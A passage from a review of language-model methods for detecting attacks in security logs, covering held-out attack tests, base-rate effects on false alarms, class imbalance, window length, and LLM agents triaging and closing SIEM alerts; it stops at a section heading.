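- The log messages have changed if an update makes sshd print "Login rejected for root" instead of "Failed password for root".

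A model that understands both wordings should be able to handle the changed message, and perhaps the new product. But a new type of attack may leave only ordinary messages in the log, and understanding their wording is then not enough to detect it.

### Ten attacks written after the rules

The most detailed test of new attack types is a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which models a company on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 devices, two clusters of production machines, and 35 log sources that produce about 415,000 events a day. The logs cover laptops and logins, approvals for production changes, job scheduling, databases, and the activity of running programs. Shared identifiers let a detector follow a person from a laptop to a login, and then to a job on a production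 machine.

The simulator injects 26 types of attack and labels every event that belongs to one. It also adds harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups. Canale fixed the detection rules when 16 of the attack types existed, then wrote the other 10 to measure how well the rules work on new types of attack. In one of these 10, an account appears in Zurich and, 40 minutes later, in São Paulo. In another, a laptop contacts an outside server about every 80 seconds.

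The table shows recall by attack case:

| | Familiar attack types | Held-out attack types |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Tuned graph fusion | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Complete pipeline with Gemini 4 | 0.88 (113 of 128) | 0.17 (14 of 81) |

The tuned rules have exceptions for people and machines that set them off during normal work. Graph fusion adds up weak signals from these rules and from statistical profiles of normal behaviour, and passes part of each signal to linked people, devices and services. The complete pipeline adds a fast path for severe signals and a final step in which Gemini 4 assesses some alerts and may close those it classifies as harmless. Canale ran the complete pipeline on separate simulated days with late-arriving logs and company reorganisations, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those in the other two rows.

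The stages before Gemini 4 caused the loss in the last row. They detected 127 of the 209 attacks, and those they missed included 67 of held-out types. All 127 detected attacks still had at least one open alert after Gemini 4 had finished. On three further simulated periods, Gemini 4 dismissed four of 128 detected attacks, two of them of held-out types. Small models fine-tuned for triage were also more likely to close alerts on held-out attacks than on familiar ones. These losses are still far smaller than the loss in the earlier stages.

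So the fall from 0.88 to 0.17 does not measure whether Gemini 4 can recognise a new kind of attack. Testing that would require giving it the events from the missed attacks. In a related experiment with a simpler pipeline, about 422,500 events a day produced only 85 alerts for the model.

The comparison also does not separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. Three of the ten held-out types copy data in bulk and leave traces in only one log. Every pipeline with a tolerable number of false alarms missed them, because none had a profile of how much data each user normally reads from each table at each hour. When Canale added such profiles, the recommended pipeline found 29 of 39 such attacks. If the three types make up three tenths of the held-out cases, and graph fusion found none of them, its recall on the other seven types was about 0.43.

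Graph fusion caught 97% of familiar attacks but only 43% of the held-out ones, most likely because the held-out types were new to it. The familiar types may also be easier to detect, since half of them are attacks on running programs, which a single rule often catches, and none of the held-out types are. But this would explain little of the gap. Even if graph fusion caught every attack on running programs, it must have caught about 94% of the other familiar attacks to reach 97% overall, assuming equal numbers of each type.

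Canale wrote the attacks, the rules and the held-out attacks, and another author might have chosen easier or harder ones. The simulated company also records every layer of its systems, which few real companies do. Canale therefore regards the positive results as best cases.

### A model that writes the rules

If old rules miss new attacks, a team could use a language model to write new rules faster. In *GenTI*, Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B to write rules for Snort and Suricata, two programs that compare network traffic with patterns of known attacks. The training data include about 150,000 such rules and 50,000 rules in YARA, a pattern language for malicious files.

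An analyst describes the suspected threat and supplies samples of the malicious traffic. The model drafts a rule, and a program tests it on harmful and harmless traffic. If the rule misses attacks or raises too many false alarms, the model uses this feedback to revise it. A last round of checks covers syntax, logic and false alarms.

The results look much better than Canale's. The full system detected 87.4% of unseen attacks, compared with about 45% for the baseline, and 98.2% of known attacks, compared with 92%. Its false-positive rate was 2.3%, compared with 8.5% for the baseline.

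However, "unseen" has a weaker meaning here. Hadi and colleagues took the attacks from traffic recordings on malware-traffic-analysis.net, a public website, and kept these recordings out of training. They describe the attack patterns as not explicitly present in the training rules, but they do not say how many recordings they used or which malware these contain, so a new recording of a familiar malware family could count as unseen. They also split their rules so that the training and test parts have the same mix of attack techniques, whereas Canale's held-out attacks are of different types from those used in training.

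The samples matter even more, because the system needs malicious traffic as input, so someone has to notice and record an attack before the model can write a rule for it. Hadi and colleagues do not state whether the samples came from the same recordings they used for scoring. At best, the 87.4% measures how well a model turns a captured attack into a rule that catches later instances. That ability would be valuable, since it could shorten the time during which a pipeline like Canale's misses a new attack, but the figure does not measure whether anything would detect the attack the first time.

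The exact figures are uncertain too. Elsewhere, the paper reports detection rates of 88.4% for unseen attacks and 94.2% for known ones. It also gives a security score of 85.9%, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless traffic that raises no alarm. With a false-positive rate of 2.3%, that score corresponds to a detection rate of only about 74%. Different test traffic might explain the gap, but the paper does not discuss it.

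### Leaving out one attack type at a time

If a test holds out one fixed set of attacks, the result depends on which attacks the researcher chose. Hadadi and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their tests of FlexLog, which combines Mistral with three classical methods. They used ADFA, a public dataset of system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system) from a Linux server under six types of attack. They held out each type in turn and included the other five in the training data. They again removed test sequences that also occurred in the training data.

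With all six types in training, FlexLog had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.71. On held-out types, recall averaged 0.80 and precision 0.63. F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.70. Flagging every sequence would give an F1 of about 0.25.

This loss is much smaller than the one in Canale's simulation, perhaps because some of the six attacks resemble each other. Two of them use the same tool, Hydra, to guess passwords for different services. When each was held out in turn, the other remained in the training data, and recall on the held-out attack was 0.91 in one case and 0.80 in the other. The web attack does not resemble any of the others as closely, and recall on it was 0.71. Resemblance does not explain everything, though, because two other attacks both install versions of the remote-control program Meterpreter, and recall on one of them was only 0.65.

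Hadadi and colleagues also ran parts of FlexLog separately, both on ADFA and on logs from software updates:

| Version | Held-out attack types, average F1 | Hadoop 2 to 3, F1 | Spark 2 to 3, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FlexLog | 0.704 | 0.982 | 0.892 |
| Classical methods only | 0.664 | 0.975 | 0.841 |
| Mistral only | 0.612 | 0.998 | 0.962 |

On new attack types, the fine-tuned language model alone does worse than the classical methods alone. Combining them works best, presumably because they make different mistakes. The combination averaged 0.710 with GPT-4o in place of Mistral, but 0.664 with Llama 3.1 8B, which was no better than using no language model.

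FlexLog scored higher on held-out attacks than its two best rivals (0.685 and 0.677), but the difference was not statistically significant. However, FlexLog was trained on 1,000 sequences, while the rivals had almost five times as many.

ADFA is a hard test for a language model because each log event is the name of a system call, without file names or commands. Adding a short description of each call to the prompt raised FlexLog's average F1 from 0.660 to 0.704. The descriptions helped even though such descriptions are public and the model's pretraining data probably included many of them.

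### When an update rewords the log

The right-hand columns of the table show the reverse pattern. For these, Hadadi and colleagues trained on logs from version 2 of Hadoop and Spark, two programs for processing large amounts of data, and tested on version 3. About a third of the templates in the Hadoop 3 log were new. Mistral on its own scored 0.998 and 0.962, better than the classical methods or the combination. DeepLog's score fell from 0.475 on Spark 2 to 0.122 on Spark 3.

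Hadadi and colleagues suggest that the classical methods lowered FlexLog's performance on Spark because only 16% of the training sequences were anomalous. They recommend using the language model alone when anomalies are this scarce. But the Spark test contains only about 72 anomalous sequences, so a few of them could change the size of Mistral's lead.

The anomalies in these logs are deliberately caused faults, such as a killed process or a network failure, and none are attacks. The test therefore measures whether a detector can recognise faults after the wording around them has changed. In a further test on Spark logs with up to 30% artificial changes to the templates, FlexLog's F1 never fell below 0.948, but many of the changes were trivial, such as an extra "so" in a long message.

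Memorised test data cannot explain Mistral's result, because the pretraining data end in August 2023 and the Hadoop and Spark logs appeared later. But the source code of both programs is public, and both newer versions were available before that date, so the pretraining data may have included the statements that print the new messages. This could have helped Mistral, and it would not have the same advantage with a company's in-house software.

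### Moving to another system

A different system is a greater change, because most of its vocabulary may be new. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao and colleagues trained XGBoost on HDFS and applied it to BGL without any BGL labels, and then did the reverse. They represented each template by the average of its word vectors, which they learned from the log templates alone. The table gives average precision:

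| | HDFS to BGL | BGL to HDFS |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Only the training system's templates visible | 0.191 | 0.089 |
| Both systems' templates visible, without target labels | 0.325 | 0.142 |

The same kind of detector scored 0.676 when trained on earlier BGL logs and tested on later ones. Transfer from HDFS is therefore better than chance but much worse than training on BGL itself. An analyst who checked the 5% of BGL windows with the highest scores would find 11% of the anomalies, or 16% if the detector had seen the BGL templates beforehand. The benefit of seeing the templates is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.107 and 0.159 for HDFS to BGL.

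Missing vocabulary explains much of the failure. When the detector's vocabulary came only from HDFS templates, 91.7% of the BGL templates contained no word in it, and all of these received the same empty vector. A pretrained language model has vectors for nearly any word, so it would not have this particular problem. The experiment therefore shows how hard the transfer is without pretraining, but not how well a language model would perform.

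In *Generality Is Not Enough*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) did use a language model, and got much better results. Their system, GeneralLog, compares each event in the new system's logs with the events of the old system. If every event in a sequence has a close match, a small neural network classifies the sequence. Otherwise, the language model Qwen3 classifies it, using similar sequences that the small network has already labelled. GeneralLog has an F1 of 0.955 when trained on HDFS and tested on BGL, and 0.949 in the other direction. When trained on OpenStack, a cloud-computing system, it has an F1 of 0.923 on BGL and 0.920 on HDFS.

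FreeLog, on which GeneralLog's small network is based, scored 0.791 when transferred from HDFS to BGL, which suggests that Qwen3 and the division of work added about 16 points. But RAGLog, which also uses a language model, scored only 0.628 on BGL when it had no labelled BGL logs to consult, because more than half of its alarms were false. Qwen3's pretraining data may also have included HDFS and BGL, a possibility that *Generality Is Not Enough* does not discuss.

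GeneralLog also needs unlabelled logs from the new system, because its small network trains on them. This requirement is reasonable for a security team that can wait a few weeks after installing a product, but it makes the task easier than judging a new system's logs from the first day. *ZeroLog* (2025), which describes a related method, also assumes no labels from the new system and reports an F1 above 0.80. *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models* (Chagna and Goldschmidt, 2026) states that nearly all published models fail on new log sources, but gives no measurements to support this. GeneralLog's scores suggest that the claim is too broad, at least for faults in old public logs.

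### Does broad pretraining help against new attacks?

A detector built on a large language model could plausibly recognise attacks that were missing from the detector's own training data, because the text used to train the language model includes incident reports, malware analyses and descriptions of hacking tools. A decision tree trained on log counts has no such source of information.

If the argument is right, language models should have their largest lead on held-out attacks that leave meaningful words in the log, such as commands and file names, and little advantage when the log consists of numbers and codes. The lead should also be smaller for attacks that became public only after the model's training ended.

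The evidence fits the prediction about numbers and codes. Mistral alone did worse than the classical methods on system calls, and in the comparison by Mehavilla and colleagues, language models did no better than XGBoost on network connection records. For logs rich in words, the support is indirect. Mistral's results on Hadoop and Spark show that a language model can apply what it has learned to new wording, but those results are for faults, not attacks. The most direct test would compare a language model with a classical method on held-out attacks in such logs, and none of these experiments does that.

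The models may also be recognising names rather than kinds of behaviour. For example, the models Sun and colleagues prompted missed an attack tool that the intruder had renamed. Knowledge from public reports helps least when an intruder changes the details those reports mention.

A model's pretraining data may already include a published attack, together with its file names, network addresses and an explanation of what happened. Researchers can keep the attack out of fine-tuning, but they usually cannot remove it from a model that someone else has trained. ADFA and the recordings on malware-traffic-analysis.net are both public, so attacks held out of fine-tuning may still have been in the pretraining data, and a high score on them could come from memorisation.

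Such memory is useful to a security team because many intruders reuse published tools. But it can mislead a team that takes the score as evidence about attacks nobody has described yet. To test whether a model detects new attacks, researchers would need ones that first appeared after its training ended, and none of the studies above selected attacks by date.

Newly simulated logs can still contain attacks that a model learned about in training. Gemini 4 cannot have memorised the events that Canale's simulator generated, but its training data probably described several of the ten held-out attacks, even though they were new to the rules. For example, security companies have warned for years about logins from two distant cities within an hour. That knowledge could not help with the 67 attacks that the pipeline missed, because the model received no alert about them.

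## What happens when attacks are rare or leave few traces?

A detector that finds 97% of the attacks in a test can raise about 300 false alarms for every attack it detects in everyday use, because attacks are much rarer there than in the test. A model also learns little about a type of attack that hardly appears in its training data. If an attack leaves only a few suspicious events, the detector can easily miss them among thousands of normal ones.

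These problems do not always occur together. Password guessing may happen daily, appear often in the training data and leave thousands of log events per attack. An employee's theft of a customer database may happen once in ten years, resemble nothing in the training data and leave a single line in the log.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Precision depends on the detector's recall r, its false-positive rate f and the base rate p, which is the share of all examined items that are attacks. Suppose a detector examines N items. Np of them are attacks, and it flags rNp of those. The other N(1 − p) items are normal, and it flags fN(1 − p) of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms cancels N:

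precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Phi-4-mini, the best fine-tuned model in *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs*, had r = 0.970 and f = 0.0291 on chunks of seven events. The table shows what it would flag in 100,000 chunks if only the base rate changed.

| Share of attack chunks | Attack chunks | Attack chunks found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (as in the test) | 9,000 | 8,730 | 2,648 | 0.77 |
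| 1% | 1,000 | 970 | 2,881 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 97 | 2,907 | 0.03 |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 10 | 2,910 | 0.003 |

The detector is equally good in every row. The number of false alarms hardly changes, but the number of attacks falls. For half of the alarms in the last row to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0001, 300 times lower than it is. Raising recall to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real.

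The researchers got about 112,700 chunks from 290 hours of recordings. At that rate, 32 computers would produce roughly 100,000 chunks in an eight-hour day. A small office of that size would therefore get about 2,900 false alarms a day, or 90 per computer. A program could merge the many alarms about the same harmless activity, but the analysts would still have far more alarms than attacks.

The formula is easier to apply in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by r/f, which is about 33 for Phi-4-mini. If one chunk in 10,000 is an attack, an alarm raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:300. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors also flagged the chunk, the odds would rise to about 1:9. The same harmless activity often triggers both detectors, so the actual gain would be smaller.

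Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two daily intrusions that each affect ten records, or one record in 50,000 overall. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that same rate, lowering recall to 70% would still leave 58% of alarms real, so the false-positive rate matters much more than recall.

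Phi-4-mini's false-positive rate is about 2,900 times the rate Axelsson called for. His detector classifies groups of ten records, which are similar in size to Phi-4-mini's chunks.

Axelsson also argued that a low absolute number of false alarms is not enough. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, his site would have 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of all alarms would be real, so he expected staff to stop paying attention. He based this expectation on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments with security staff.

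He acknowledged that his base rate is an assumption, and two intrusions a day is a lot for such a small site. If attacks are rarer, the requirement is even stricter. The required rate also depends on whether the detector judges whole sessions or single lines, since judging sessions involves fewer decisions.

### How many attacks a team finds within its alert budget

A security team may not know its base rate, but it usually knows how many false alarms it can check in a day. Recall within an alert budget uses that number as its limit. The evaluator sorts alerts from highest to lowest score, goes down the list until the next false alarm would exceed the budget, and counts the attacks found. Suppose there are three attacks, and the sorted alerts are real, false, real, false, false, real. With a budget of two false alarms, the analysts stop before the third false alarm and find two of the three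 attacks.

Ranking alarms requires a score for each one. A model that only outputs "normal" or "suspicious" doesn't help analysts decide which of its 2,900 alarms to read first.

Canale measured recall with a limit of ten false alarms a day in his simulated company of 200 employees. The table covers detectors that run before the language model in his design.

| Detector | False alarms per day, all alerts | Recall, all alerts | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
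|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (rules for single events) | 4,640 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Event-order model | 14,000 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Profiles of normal behaviour | 317 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Fusion with rarity weighting | 30 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| The same fusion, with tuned rules | 11 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Graph fusion, with tuned rules | 19 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Signatures have the highest recall when all alerts are counted, but they detect nothing within the budget. The event-order model uses the same top-K rule as DeepLog, with K = 10, but counts past sequences instead of training a neural network. It raises more false alarms than any other detector in the table.

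Fusion does better because it combines signals about the same person, device or service and gives little weight to rules that fire often. A signal's weight is w = s / (1 + n/10), where s is its score and n is the number of times its rule fires per day. With a score of 0.9, a rule that fires once a day has a weight of 0.82, while one that fires 200 times a day has a weight of 0.04. Each new signal changes the risk as follows:

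new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk)(1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each produce a risk of 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7.

How Canale combines signals makes a large difference to its recall within the budget. Recall was 0.02 when it added the signals, 0.10 with the formula above but a weaker penalty for frequent rules, and 0.49 with the stronger penalty. Without a budget, all three versions had a recall of 0.61 or 0.62, so the improvement comes almost entirely from ranking.

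Tuning also contributes a lot. The tuned rules reach 0.52 without fusion, so fusion scores 11 to 19 percentage points higher than they do.

When Canale increased the number of people and the amount of traffic tenfold, signatures raised 65,000 false alarms a day. Recall within the budget fell from 0.62 to 0.32 for one of the better pipelines, which sends severe rule matches straight to analysts and fuses the rest. It fell because each attack competed with ten times as much harmless activity for the same ten places. The test is harsh, though, because a company with 2,000 employees would probably have more analysts.

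Finding the threshold that reaches the false-alarm limit also requires labels, which a working team does not have. Canale therefore set thresholds on three simulated periods and applied them to seven others. The recall of the tuned fusion pipelines changed by at most one percentage point, but each pipeline exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven periods.

A daily false-alarm budget does not remove the base-rate problem either. The simulation has about 35 attacks a day. If there were one attack a month and the error rates stayed the same, analysts who checked ten false alarms a day would go through about 420 for each attack that graph fusion found. A budget of one false alarm a day would reduce that to about 46, and graph fusion still has a recall of 0.65 at that budget. A small team might do better with the smaller budget.

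Results on real logs were much worse. Canale ran the detectors on 1.05 billion login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include 169 attack cases staged by a test team. Profiles of normal behaviour found 37% of the cases but raised 32,000 false alarms a day, because legitimate users also log in to unfamiliar machines all the time. Fusion with an added neural network produced the only useful alert that fitted within the budget, and it covered 19 cases. Canale attributes the failure to having only one log source, since fusion had no other source to confirm a weak signal.

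### Attack types that are rare in the data

An overall score mostly reflects the common types of attack. Suppose a test contains 950 password-guessing attacks and 50 stolen sessions. A detector that catches every password-guessing attack and no stolen session has an overall recall of 0.95. Averaging the recall of the two types gives 0.50, which makes the failure visible.

In Canale's simulation, signatures detect 90% of the attacks on running programs but only 38% of those that misuse non-human accounts, such as those of services and machines. Their overall recall of 0.73 therefore greatly overstates their recall on the second group. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* does not report recall for each attack technique, so the 29 attack chunks that Phi-4-mini missed could be a random mixture of techniques or could include every trace of one technique.

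Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HSMLog*, do report results by attack type. They studied logs from hardware security modules, devices that store an organisation's cryptographic keys. They inserted 100 attack cases of five types into real industrial logs and compared older detectors with their own, a fine-tuned small language model with added policy checks. The table shows the number of cases found, overall and for three of the types.

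| Detector | All types (of 100) | Use of deleted objects (of 20) | Policy violations (of 21) | Slow probing (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 82 | 10 | 19 | 17 |
| LogLLM | 82 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| PLELog | 89 | 12 | 21 | 18 |
| HSMLog | 96 | 18 | 21 | 18 |

PLELog, the best of the older detectors by F1, misses 8 of the 20 cases in which a program tries to use an object after its deletion. If such cases made up only 2% of the test, PLELog's overall recall would be about 0.95, and the weakness would hardly show. Some of these misses may be due to the scoring, since an alert had to cover 75% of the events in these cases, compared with 50% for most other types.

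HSMLog's training data contained no policy violations, and it finds them by giving the model the company's written rules. Without this policy check, it found 78 cases instead of 96. The check alone found 21 cases, with exactly as many events as the 21 policy violations contain, so it probably found all of them. That would mean the fine-tuned model alone found only about 3 of the 21 policy violations, compared with 75 of the 79 cases of types it had trained on.

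LogLLM found 18 policy violations without examples of them, so missing examples are not the whole explanation. HSMLog's model may also have partly detected other violations. Without the policy check, it had 12 more false alarms, and some of these were probably alerts that covered too few events of a real violation to count as detections.

Class imbalance, where one class has far more training examples than another, can stop a model from detecting anything. If 1% of the examples are attacks, a model that always answers "normal" is wrong only 1% of the time, and training may settle on that answer. Chagna and Goldschmidt report this outcome for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which labelled every log sample normal. They also tested LogBERT on sets of 10,000 samples with different shares of attacks:

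| Share of attacks | Accuracy | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.995 | none present |
| 20% | 0.794 | 0 of 2,000 |
| 40% | 0.598 | 0 of 4,000 |
| 80% | 0.198 | 0 of 8,000 |
| 100% | 0.342 | 3,418 of 10,000 |

From 20% to 80%, LogBERT detects no attacks, and its accuracy follows the share of normal samples. This supports Chagna and Goldschmidt's objection to accuracy as a metric.

The paper's conclusion that LogBERT itself starts to detect attacks when they make up 80% of the test is less convincing, because the table shows no detections at that level. The jump to 34% detection when the test contains only attacks is also strange, since a detector with that rate should still find about 2,700 of 8,000 attacks when normal samples are mixed in. Either the attack samples differed between tests or something in the set-up depended on the mixture, and the paper does not explain which.

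Researchers have countered imbalance in training in different ways. Guan and colleagues repeated the rare class, Wu and colleagues made errors on anomalies count 50 times as much as other errors, and Chagna and Goldschmidt built a dataset in which about 35% of the data is attack-related.

A high share of attacks is reasonable in training data but misleading in test data. With Phi-4-mini's error rates, precision would be 0.95 on data with 35% attacks. Chagna and Goldschmidt publish only their own model's speed and cost, not its detection scores, so no published measurement supports their claim that it reduces false alarms.

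Training on such data also makes a model overestimate the probability of an attack when attacks are rare. Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate on data with 35% attacks, and it gives a session a 99% probability of being an attack. If only one session in 10,000 is an attack in everyday use, the starting odds are about 5,400 times lower, and the correct probability is about 1.8%. A team can correct for this by raising the threshold if the model outputs a probability.

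### Attacks that leave few events

Because perplexity is an average, a lone attack event counts for less the longer the window is. Suppose a model gives every normal event a probability of 0.9 and one attack event a probability of 0.01. The perplexity of a window without the attack event is 1.11 at any length. The attack event raises it as follows:

| Events in the window | Perplexity with one attack event |
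|---|---|
| 10 | 1.74 |
| 20 | 1.39 |
| 50 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 |

In a window of 100 events, the attack raises perplexity only from 1.11 to 1.16. A harmless window would score the same if its events had an average probability of 0.86 instead of 0.9, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. The 100-event window would need five attack events to reach 1.39, the score of the 20-event window.

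One solution is to score events individually, as Otsu and colleagues do before they smooth the scores. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025), which studies logs from vehicles' electronic control units, applies its perplexity and top-K thresholds only to the next token, so the rest of the window provides context but is not averaged into the score. However, the detector then makes many more decisions, each of which can produce a false alarm.

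Shortening the window also reduces dilution, but it can remove the context that makes an event suspicious. *Beyond Window-Based Detection* (2025) gives the example of a service that enters an error state soon after starting and then times out repeatedly. A window that contains only one of the timeouts looks like a routine error.

Wu and colleagues measured recall on their 100 attack cases as 98% with windows of 10 events, 96% with 20, 70% with 25 and 64% with 50. They attribute the fall to dilution by unrelated activity, but dilution alone would probably cause a more gradual fall. The average case has about 16 events, so going from 20 events to 25 lowers the attack's share of a window only from about 80% to 64%. The main detector used windows of 20 events, and Wu and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the model for the other lengths. If they did not, part of the fall may come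 from the unfamiliar window lengths.

*LogGPT: Exploring ChatGPT for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023), which describes a different system from the LogGPT of Han and colleagues, seems to show the opposite, since larger windows usually gave ChatGPT a higher F1. In one setting on the Spirit log, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.69 when the window size increased from 10 to 50. But ChatGPT flagged about two thirds of the normal windows at both sizes, and recall was already 98.5% at size 10.

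Judging by the precision figures, the share of anomalous windows rose from about 34% to 42%, as expected, since longer windows are more likely to include an anomaly. That increase alone would raise F1 from 0.51 to 0.60 for a program that flags every window. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from the higher base rate rather than from the extra context.

The best window length also depends on the attack. In *Network Traffic Decomposition for Anomaly Detection* (2014), which uses network traffic instead of logs, window length hardly affected the detection of floods of requests. Port scans, in which an intruder tries many entry points, were easiest to detect with windows of 4 to 12 hours. *CSCLog* (2023) reports that its log detector scored best with windows of 19 events and worse with shorter or longer ones. *Cyber Dynamics I* (2026) uses four window lengths, from 30 seconds to 15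 minutes, because short windows help detect bursts and longer ones help detect slow changes.

The rule for labelling a window can also remove faint attacks from a test. *Cyber Dynamics I* considers two thresholds for labelling a window anomalous, 5% and 50% malicious activity. Under the 50% threshold, a window with 10% malicious activity is labelled normal, so flagging it counts as a false alarm.

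### Slow attacks and attacks visible only as volume

An intruder can also spread an attack over time. The HSMLog test included 19 cases of slow probing, in which occasional queries about unrelated keys are mixed into routine activity, and HSMLog detected 18 of them. But these cases were probably not very slow. In training, a window of 20 events counted as an attack only if it contained a complete case, and the average case of this type had about 15 events. That leaves room for only about five routine events among them, whereas a patient intruder might let thousands pass.

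Fusion can connect events that are further apart, but only for a limited time. In Canale's design, an entity's risk halves every six hours. Two signals that each have a weight of 0.5 trigger an alert if they arrive together, because the risk reaches 0.75 and the threshold is 0.7. If they arrive a day apart, the first has faded to 0.03 when the second arrives, and the risk reaches only 0.52. An intruder who takes one such step a day would never cross the threshold.

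When Canale increased the memory's half-life from 1 hour to 24 hours, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, and recall within the budget fell from 0.56 to 0.33. Harmless signals accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. He recommends a separate detector for slow attacks.

Fusion works better when faint signals are only hours apart. Canale simulated groups of three weak anomalies involving the same person or service, such as a login at an unusual hour, a new device and a small rise in the amount of data read. Signatures detected 25% of these groups, and fusion with rarity weighting detected 70%, at 30 false alarms a day.

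Some attacks produce many events that each look ordinary. A service that copies a whole table makes the same kind of read it makes every day, but far more often. Perplexity can even fall during such an attack. If a model has learned that one read usually follows another and gives each further read a probability of 0.98, a long run of reads has a perplexity of only 1.02.

Counting works better here. Canale's hourly profiles compare the number of rows read, or the amount of data copied between sites, with the usual level. They found most of the bulk-copying attacks that his other detectors had missed.

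The hour of the day mattered because nightly backups copy about 30 times as much data between sites as daytime traffic does. Profiles that ignored the hour found only 2 of the 14 attacks that copied data between sites and raised 10 false alerts, all during the backups. The hourly profiles found 7 of those attacks.

A language model that reads a hundred log lines at a time cannot work out such totals. Another program would have to calculate them and add them to the model's input, as SHIELD does with its command counts.

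## Can a language model be trusted to close alerts?

The evidence supports letting a model close some alerts, but only within fixed limits. In the most detailed test, five common kinds of agent closed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. A redesigned agent closed only 3%, but nearly all the attack alerts in that test came from noisy web scanning. In a simulated company, models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also removed 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. Limiting what the model could close and putting better detectors in front of it cut that loss to under 2%.

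### Why closing is the riskier decision

Teams run models on their detectors' output because detectors raise more alerts than people can check. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a multi-agent triage system, describes security teams that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites one study in which nearly 99% of alerts were false and industry reports that put the share at 40% to 45%. At five minutes per alert, 20,000 alerts a day would keep about 200 analysts busy. A model that only adds comments to each alert would hardly reduce that number, because most of the reduction in work comes from alerts that no person opens.

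Wrongly closing an alert can do far more harm than leaving a harmless one open. As *REFINE* explains, a harmless alert that the system fails to close stays in the queue, whereas a wrongly closed alert can leave an intrusion running. An analyst who opens the harmless alert will usually correct the error within minutes, but nobody may ever notice the wrongly closed one. A system that learns from past verdicts could also repeat the mistake, because it would treat the closed alert as an example of harmless activity. *REFINE* therefore sets a fixed requirement for recall on high-risk alerts and tries to close as many harmless alerts as possible while meeting it.

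### Five agents and 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues (October 2026) built ALERT-BENCH to test this decision. They replayed four days of recorded company logs, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. Starting from a single alert, the agent can search for other alerts by rule, machine and time, follow a user or address through the logs, count events, and look for spikes. A program then compares its decision with a hidden label.

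The study compared five common ways of organising such an agent, all using GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a decision | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after the previous result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
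| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest approach did best. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and did worst.

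The five agents often missed different alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one agent, and all five missed only 26. If a team ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them flagged, it would miss 12% of the attack alerts. Analysts would also receive 143 harmless alerts, and in total 27% of all alerts would reach them.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues examined the record of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring problems.

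**Agents treated empty searches as evidence that an alert was harmless.** ReAct closed 69 of the 70 attack alerts for which its searches found nothing, compared with 47 of the 155 for which at least one search returned records. An empty result may mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or name. Across all five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 211 of these (18%) were part of the attack. Attack alerts also make up 18% of the whole test, so an alert closed after an empty search was as likely to be part of the attack as one picked at random.

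The link may not be entirely causal, since some alerts may be both hard to search for and hard to judge. But when Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated similar shares of the attack alerts, 72% and 70%. ReAct did worse partly because it more often found no records.

**Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected.** Self-Refine corrected 16 errors and turned 79 correct decisions into errors, in most cases without retrieving anything new. False alarms rose from 8 to 65, and missed attack alerts rose slightly. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong, and its missed attack alerts rose from 104 to 158.

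**Agents did not check more carefully before closing an alert.** They ran about as many searches before closing as before escalating, and in four of the five designs fewer of them found anything. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing and 1.24 before escalating. This partly overlaps with the problem of empty searches, because an agent that finds suspicious records has a reason to escalate. Still, none of the five designs required stronger evidence for closing an alert, even though closing ends the investigation.

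### A redesigned agent

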